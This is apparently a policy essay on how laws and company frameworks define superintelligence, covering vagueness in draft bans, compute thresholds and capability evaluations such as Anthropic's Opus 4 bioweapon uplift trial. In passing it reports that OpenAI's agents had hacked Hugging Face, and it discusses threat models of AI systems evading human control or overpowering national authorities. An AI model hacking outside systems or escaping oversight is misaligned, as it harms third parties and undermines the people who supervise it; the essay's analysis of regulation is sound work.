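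The ban would also be vaguer if the six traits were only examples, because prosecutors could then add any other characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might include good memory or fast chips. That would resemble the clause in *Johnson*, where a vague phrase followed a list of named crimes. A complete list would avoid this problem.

The word "possess" extends the ban to people who don't build AI models. Someone who has downloaded a capable open model to a home computer possesses it, but may never have tested whether it can deceive people or hack. The looser vagueness test for business regulation doesn't fit a hobbyist very well.

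### Can a law use danger before the danger appears?

Defining superintelligence by what it could do to a country has the advantage that nobody needs to decide which humans to compare it with or how many domains count. A forgetful system that was brilliant at cyberattacks could fall short of AGI and still meet ControlAI's definition, because the definition is based on the harm that worries its drafters.

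The legal case against such definitions is mainly about timing:

1. A ban on superintelligence is useful only if officials can enforce it before a catastrophe.
2. A definition based on a catastrophic outcome gives officials nothing to measure until that outcome is close or has happened.
3. So the law should define the ban by earlier capabilities that people can test.

ControlAI could reply that step 2 misreads its wording. The bill covers a system that "can" overcome the authorities, so nobody has to wait for it to try. Laws often depend on what a thing could do, as when inspectors close an unsafe bridge before it collapses.

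That answers the literal objection, but an inspector would still have to prove what a system could do. Engineers know how bridges fail and can calculate the load a particular bridge will bear. Nobody can test an AI system by having it fight the British army. An inspector would have to test it on smaller tasks and then imagine how it would behave in a real conflict, assuming some number of copies, amount of money and access to networks. Two competent inspectors could agree about every test result and still make different assumptions about the conflict.

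Whether a system counts as a superintelligence also depends on the defenders. If the police and intelligence services improved their computer security, a system that could once have defeated them might no longer count, even though nobody had changed it, and if the government cut the security budget, an old system could become a superintelligence. That may be reasonable in a law about national security, but it makes compliance difficult for a developer, who doesn't know how good the army's defences are.

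The draft is also ambiguous about whether a system has to be able to overcome all four authorities or only one, because it lists them with an "and". "Circumvent" is also much weaker than "neutralise", since plenty of ordinary criminals circumvent the police. A system that helped a gang avoid arrest wouldn't normally do serious damage to national security, so the rest of the definition should exclude it. But a system that helped a foreign spy might be a borderline case.

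ControlAI and Sobel had earlier tried a different wording in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Under ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a superintelligence had to be able to compromise national security by itself, evade human control and "upend international stability". That last ability would be harder to test for than anything in the new draft. The new draft is an improvement, but a criminal prosecution under it would still be difficult without its clauses on precursors.

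The part of the American bill about disempowering humanity has the same difficulties on a larger scale. Its drafters seem to have accepted the timing argument anyway, since both bans rely on earlier warning signs. But many of those warning signs are useful abilities. A model that can break into networks can also find their weaknesses before criminals do. Casar has said that he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but a model good enough to design new medicines may also know a good deal about poisons and viruses. A definition based on danger may apply too late, but a list of precursors may cover systems that would never have hurt anyone.

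### What a British prosecutor would have to prove

The draft requires the Home Secretary to specify four "precursor skills" in regulations: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money or other resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has a skill only if it can exercise that skill "independently". It still counts as acting independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the humans only supply resources or carry out the system's instructions.

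The draft makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. It treats any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained a model to be much better at hacking without supervision could therefore commit the offence even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

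The recklessness offence is more complicated. Suppose a London company trains a model to write better software, and the finished model turns out to be far better than its predecessor at breaking into networks on its own. The prosecution would go roughly like this:

1. There must have been a substantial risk that the company's work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The draft presumes that this risk existed, because the work led to a material improvement in hacking.
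2. The company must have failed to consider the risk properly, or have gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped.
3. If the company broke a government rule on precautions at the time, such as a duty to filter its training data, and the breach was materially connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

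Under the presumption, prosecutors don't have to show that the model was anywhere near defeating the army, which makes the ban much easier to enforce. A conviction could also depend more on the meaning of "material" than on the definition of superintelligence.

Under the draft, an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. "Meaningful" is hardly clearer than "material", so the definition mostly leaves the decision to experts. Courts often ask what a competent doctor or engineer would have thought, but doctors share training and published standards, while AI evaluators still dispute what their tests measure. The draft doesn't explain what happens when two qualified evaluators disagree. Regulations could set thresholds on particular tests, but the results would count as evidence without being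 conclusive.

The bill also has a drafting problem, because the expert test applies "for the purposes of this section", meaning the section about precautions. The sections that create the offence and the presumption also refer to a material improvement, but the only definition they take from elsewhere in the bill is that of "precursor skill". A judge would probably apply the expert test to those sections anyway, but it would be better to make this explicit in a bill that carries life imprisonment.

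The draft also doesn't specify what an improvement is measured against. Suppose evaluators think a gain of ten points on a hacking test is meaningful and a gain of five isn't. As in the puzzle of the heap, a company could release eight models in a row, each five points better than the last, and gain forty points without making a material improvement over the previous model. The draft has a partial remedy. When a skill reaches or approaches a level that poses a material risk to security, the Home Secretary can order a company to stop for up to six months at a time. That power depends on the level of the skill, so a company can't avoid it by improving in small steps.

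### Does the intent requirement help?

The British draft helps developers whose models surprise them. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company ignored warnings or test results. Companies that report accidents could also get some protection under a scheme that the government would have to create.

It helps much less with uncertainty about what the words mean. A developer may know exactly how much a model's hacking score rose but not whether a court will consider the increase meaningful. Schlangen notes that the American bill also punishes reckless violations, so a company that knew a trait might be present and continued anyway could face prosecution even if it didn't intend to break the law.

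Recklessness in English criminal law normally requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. The British draft goes further by covering someone who "failed to give due consideration" to a risk, who might never have noticed it. An individual engineer who participates in the activities behind an offence also counts as having committed it, with a defence only for those who had no intention of taking part, couldn't reasonably have known about the activities, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them.

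British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a convicted developer could go to the European Court of Human Rights. The developer might cite *Liivik v. Estonia*, in which that court rejected a conviction for causing "significant damage" because Estonian judges had extended the phrase to cover mere risks. The government would cite *Cantoni v. France*, in which the court accepted grey areas as long as the law is clear in most cases and a business can get good advice. Detailed regulations published before anyone faced charges would make the government's position much stronger, because without them a lawyer would have little basis for advising the London company.

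The clause on automating AI research gives clearer guidance. It lists six kinds of work, including designing experiments and training models, and the test is whether an AI system does them with "material autonomy". This means, in part, that no human specified or approved its aims and methods before each material stage. A company could therefore comply by having a person approve each stage. But the rule that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count appears only in the clause about precursor skills, so a company might try to escape the ban on automated research by paying somebody to approve everything the AI proposes.

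### The case for banning it anyway

Supporters of the bans would say these problems matter less than what happens without a law. Sanders points out that the heads of the leading companies admit they don't fully understand their own technology. If they can't tell where dangerous systems begin, that is a reason to stop early, though a law that does so will inevitably cover some harmless systems. Sobel likewise argues that Britain should treat superintelligence as a national security threat "while we still have time to act".

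The companies have also made promises with equally fuzzy triggers. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI promised to "halt further development", and Meta to "stop development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. If such a trigger is clear enough for a company to adopt, the sponsors can fairly ask why it is too vague for Congress. The obvious answer is that misjudging a criminal law can send an engineer to prison, whereas a company that misjudges its own promise suffers some embarrassment. This is a good reason to write the law more carefully rather than to have no law.

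Some critics accept much of the sponsors' case. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he objects to a permanent ban. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build systems of greater "intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them.

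Those words are about as vague as anything in the three bills. Nobody knows exactly what "high assurance" means either. But the uncertainty does less harm under a permit system, because a developer who is unsure can apply and get an answer before building anything. Under a criminal ban, the answer may come from a jury years later. Permits still give the authority a lot of discretion, so they reduce the lack of fair notice more than the danger of arbitrary decisions.

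The American bill would create a kind of permit system. After the pause ended, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to submit their plans to the new department before starting work. If the department could also give binding rulings on whether a planned system would have one of the six traits, much of the notice problem would go away.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" directed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. This would remove the comparison with human intelligence and the question of who can overthrow whom, but the bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. Schlangen reports that the current bill uses the phrase once and never defines it.

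Hawley's S. 2938 avoids most of these difficulties because its main duty doesn't depend on the definition of superintelligence. A company has to take part in the testing programme if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, a number it can calculate in advance. The bill also contains many vague terms, including "scheming behavior" and the "significant erosion of civil liberties", but these describe incidents to watch for, so a developer doesn't have to interpret them to know whether the programme covers its model.

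## Can training compute stand in for intelligence?

A company planning a training run knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, but it can't know whether the finished model will outperform people in most domains. A law based on training compute therefore spares developers the guesswork that a ban on superintelligence would involve. It is harder to tell whether the number of arithmetic operations used in training tracks anything that a legislature has reason to regulate.

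### Why legislators count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the Commission uses training compute to help identify these models. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", but the Commission decided that it wasn't feasible to list the tasks such a model must perform. It wanted conditions that were simple to check. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data into a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present.

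The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that the companies that run or monitor computing facilities could verify the figure, so officials may be able to check it too.

A high enough compute threshold also exempts most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is small. A university laboratory with a modest model would fall below the threshold and wouldn't need legal advice on whether its model counts as a superintelligence.

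### Working out the total

For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

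Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25, and the law would presume that the model poses systemic risk. The two models would be almost equally capable, but the company can calculate which side of the threshold each is on.

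A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. A company with 10,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would cross the EU's threshold on the thirtieth day of training.

Like an IQ score, the estimate of training compute has measurement error. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company could honestly report 9.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

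Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much data.

### The laws in December 2026

Four laws now use training compute to pick out the most advanced models.

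| | Line in FLOP | Status | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | the developer can argue that the model is an exception |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 | in force since January 2026 | must be a foundation model |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | takes effect in January 2027 | close to California's |
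| Korea's AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 | in force since January 2026 | must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk |

The American figure comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains in state law. Korea's science ministry also used it. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world had reached 10^26 yet but that it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily.

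Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that Korea's duties include a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that exceeding the compute threshold triggers these duties only if the system also uses cutting-edge technology and is risky enough to significantly affect people's safety or basic rights. A developer above the threshold could therefore still dispute whether its system's effects would be significant.

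The tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the others affects how real models are classified. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but it falls outside Korea's high-performance class and isn't a frontier model in California. The thresholds may serve different purposes, since California's law is mainly about transparency and catastrophic risk, while the EU is also concerned with a model's effect on its market. If they all have the same purpose, at least one must be badly placed.

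### The presumption and its exceptions

The EU presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so. It may attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, such as poor benchmark results. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer and rule out the argument that the model is harmless because the company has added safeguards. The developer also has to comply while it waits for an answer.

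The developer usually has to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The definition doesn't specify whether that means the best three models or the best thirty. The Commission says the phrase doesn't refer to a fixed level and expects the standard to rise as models improve. So the precise compute threshold stands in for a concept that is about as vague as some definitions of AGI.

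This vagueness does much less damage here than in a criminal ban. A developer who is unsure whether its model is among the most advanced still knows what to do, because the duties apply until the Commission agrees to lift them. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the developer is denied an exemption but does not face prison. Developers that ignore the rules can still be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

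The Commission can also designate dangerous models that fall below the Act's compute threshold. It must consider criteria in one of the Act's annexes, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory note to the Act, adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Nobody has assigned weights to these criteria, so two officials could reach different verdicts about the same model. A designated developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, which gives the developer fair notice but still leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

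Schwab and colleagues found that only two of the twenty jurisdictions they examined, the EU and Korea, combine a capability trigger with a power to designate models. Most of the others rely on written descriptions of the models they cover. California's law includes no power to designate, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside its frontier class even if its test results were alarming.

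The EU has a second, lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model's actual generality can override this test. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and a smaller model may count if it is unusually versatile. These exceptions are sensible, but a developer who relies on one still has to argue about how general its model is.

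### Which operations count?

Adding up operations sounds like bookkeeping, but somebody has to decide which ones belong in the total. The AI Act includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release. The Commission considers it impossible to list these exhaustively, so its guidelines tell developers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then make some exceptions:

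| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| the main training run and later fine-tuning | safety tests and other diagnostic work |
| generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
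| | experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans" |

The last exception is already awkward because it may depend on whether a human or an AI does the research. When a researcher runs an experiment, discovers a better training method and uses it, the experiment doesn't count. If an AI agent runs the experiment and rewrites the training program itself, the operations may count because no human has learnt anything, even though the contribution to the new model is the same. The guidelines don't settle this, and such experiments could become a large share of a company's computing as AI systems do more of the research.

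Still, these disputes are narrower than disputes about intelligence. The Commission can resolve one by adding a line to its list, and it expects the list to change.

The guidelines also handle a company that improves its model in many small steps better than the British draft ban does. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model. If a company starts with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 10^24 in each update, the third update takes the total over the threshold.

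The rule for those who modify another developer's model is looser. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large. It chose the fraction as another proxy, in this case for a "significant change" in the model.

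### How a fixed line drifts

The examples from ordinary law work because each proxy has a fairly stable relationship to what it stands for. A given level of blood alcohol impairs drivers about as much today as it did ten years ago. Training compute is a less stable proxy because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes C / r^t. For a capability that needs 10^25 operations at the start:

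| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10 times (best guess) | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year, so a fixed compute threshold can miss increasingly capable models. On the best guess, a model that only just crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold could be matched two years later by one trained with barely enough compute to count as general-purpose. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a developer could match it after one year with half the compute.

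These numbers are very uncertain. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", partly because AI companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several estimates of around three- or fourfold. The table also assumes that small and large models gain equally, which may not be true. Ho cites a study in which a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If better methods help most in the largest training runs, the compute requirement probably falls more slowly as it gets smaller, which would make the bottom right of the table too pessimistic.

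*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at about thirteenfold. But prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete, which doesn't reduce the number of operations that training requires. After removing those effects, *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms account for only about a threefold gain a year.

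### More capability for the same number

Training compute can also misrank models from the same period. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 was still the more capable model.

Some of the improvement in recent models comes from letting them reason for longer when they answer a question, and that computation doesn't count as training. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the user can recognise a correct solution. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The model and its legal status are unchanged, but a user who can pay for the extra attempts has a far more useful tool.

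Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The EU's guidelines leave the larger model's training out of the smaller one's total. Including it would put some very weak models over the threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

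Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It can dramatically change what a model does while barely increasing the total training compute.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker pointed out that small models regularly beat much larger ones, so the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Hooker added that legislators were assuming they could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, when even developers couldn't. Hooker wanted thresholds that were updated as the field changed, combined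 with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy and shouldn't by itself determine what a developer has to do about a model's risks. But regulators have to decide which models to look at first, and Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available measure for this because it correlates with capability and officials can know it early and verify it. They thought crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine what else the developer has to do.

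The two positions are closer than they look. Hooker's criticisms are a strong argument against a law that bans every model above a compute threshold, because such a law would punish people for building harmless models. They are a much weaker argument against a law that requires a few rich companies to run some tests, because a company whose model turns out to be harmless has only wasted some time and money.

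But Heim and Koessler's reply covers only models above the threshold, and the drift matters most for dangerous models below it. The first models to reach a new capability usually take a lot of compute, so the filter would probably catch them. It would miss imitations trained with less compute a year or two later, possibly by less careful developers.

Later work has mostly agreed with Heim and Koessler that training compute is useful as an initial filter, while accepting more of Hooker's concerns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded in 2025 that legislators shouldn't use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an inexpensive first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers it useful for identifying models that deserve attention, but not for governing what happens after training. It notes that even the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold leaves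 run-time computation as an open problem. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, is less sympathetic, calling Korea's compute threshold blunt and preferring oversight based on how systems perform.

Some people want to use compute thresholds for far more than filtering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to pause AI development, because officials can act on them before dangerous capabilities appear. That is an advantage over waiting for test results. But a false positive does far more harm when it triggers a pause, so the threshold would have to be much more accurate than anyone currently knows how to make it.

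### Should the number go up or down?

The obvious response to an outdated compute threshold is to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law, but so far it hasn't. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. California's officials can only recommend a new figure, which the state legislature would have to adopt.

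People who agree that the EU's compute threshold is out of date disagree about what is wrong with it. France and Germany have pushed to raise it so that fewer local companies fall under the rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Most of them can't be among "the most advanced models" on any natural reading. If each developer has a good argument for an exemption, exemptions will become routine, and the Commission will spend its time deciding case by case which models are advanced. The threshold was supposed to avoid that question.

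Gains in training efficiency, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations was dangerous in 2024, an equally dangerous one can now be trained with fewer. By Ho's best guess, the threshold should already have fallen to about 10^23. But the Commission regards 10^23 as typical for models with only a billion parameters, so a threshold that low would cover a great many models that nobody worries about.

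Each argument is correct for a different purpose. A legislature that wants to supervise frontier developers should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. One that fears a particular capability, such as help with making a virus, should lower it as that capability takes less compute to achieve. The AI Act lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the threshold, but the first is mainly a reason to lower it, while the second is mainly a reason to raise it because more companies can afford large training runs.

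A compute threshold therefore removes nearly all the vagueness from the trigger, and with it most of the fair notice problem. The remaining difficulty is whether the number fits its purpose, and counting compute more carefully won't improve that. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. Its drafters had a specific danger in mind, so they could ask how much compute was relevant to it, which nobody can ask about intelligence in general.

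## Can capability evaluations draw the line instead?

A compute threshold works better when its drafters have a particular danger in mind, as with the lower threshold for biological models. The leading AI companies test for the dangerous ability itself, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and plan stronger precautions once a model has it.

Capability evaluations avoid some of the hardest questions about AGI, such as how much weight to give mathematics relative to memory. But how much a model helps someone make a weapon is also a matter of degree, and someone still has to turn many test results into a yes or no.

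### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI reduced its risk levels to two, High and Critical, in April 2025. OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, and the table shows them as of September 2025. Italics in the table mark the vaguest words.

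| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI (High level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | *significantly* helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophic damage | giving novices *meaningful* help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | giving actors with few or moderate resources enough help to cause extra harm on a *severe* scale |
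| Cyberattacks | none | automating whole attacks on *reasonably hardened* targets, or finding and exploiting *operationally relevant* flaws | giving *sufficient* help with *high-impact* attacks to cause extra harm on a *severe* scale |
| AI research | replacing all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or *dramatically* accelerating progress | being as useful as a *highly performant* mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | *substantially* accelerating AI progress, or automating any AI research team's work at comparable cost |

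Two biologists could watch the same novice use the same model and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful", and no further test would settle it. But the drafters define some terms more precisely than the table suggests. Anthropic has a second, higher biological threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In footnotes, it explains that "a small number" of experts means something like hundreds, that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the weapon should be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. "Competitive" cost in the research threshold means within a factor of five. Two officials could still disagree about a model after reading these definitions, but they would have the same kind of team in mind.

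The baseline year matters too. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher biological threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. If the baseline were the previous year's model instead, each release might add only a little help, and these small increases could add up to a large one without any single release providing "meaningful" assistance.

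The companies also disagree about which dangers deserve a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's main policy.

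### Why Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under its ordinary protections, called ASL-2, or a stricter set called ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect that month let a model stay under ASL-2 only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

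Anthropic's system card for the model describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders then scored the plans:

| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
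| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's improvement was about 2.5 times, slightly below the first figure. With a baseline of 25%, an improvement of 2.8 times would mean a score of 70%, well within the error margin around Opus 4's 63%. The baseline is also uncertain, so if the two scores were at opposite ends of their margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). As with Freddie Lee Hall's IQ score of 71, the margin of error was too wide to tell which side of the line the true value was on.

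Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated ASL-3, which meant automatic filters for dangerous biological questions and more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its servers. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2.

The policy required strict protections unless Anthropic could show that Opus 4 was far from the line, so doubt counted in favour of caution. If it had required them only for models that had definitely crossed the line, a result of 2.53 would have left Opus 4 under the ordinary protections. Erring towards caution seems right, since a false positive mostly stops some biologists from getting answers to legitimate questions, while a false negative could contribute to an epidemic.

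It doesn't remove the vagueness, though. Sonnet 4, at 1.70, was far enough from the threshold and Opus 4, at 2.53, wasn't, but a model at 2.1 might have been judged either way. A middle band for doubtful cases has fuzzy edges too, as Hampton and Aina found when they let people answer "possibly".

### Two decisions in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without much human help:

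- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems"
- invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal

People could easily disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". The announcement cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't check how close the case was.

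OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It did this partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had recently hacked Hugging Face. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI seems to have worked out much of its response after the problem arose.

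Anthropic made an even stranger decision on 10 November. It concerned the threshold for AI research, which the company can meet by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress as well as by building a model that replaces its researchers. The acceleration route has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. It has to beat both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three model generations.
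2. Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times as much efficiency, for a 9-fold gain in total. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the company would need about that much in a single year.

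In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the example above, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's own estimate as about double the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

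People who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

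Then, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's direction. But Anthropic had then crossed a capability threshold without identifying any model that had the capability.

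A good reason to count expectations is that by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, or name the models expected to cause it.

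### What does "can" mean?

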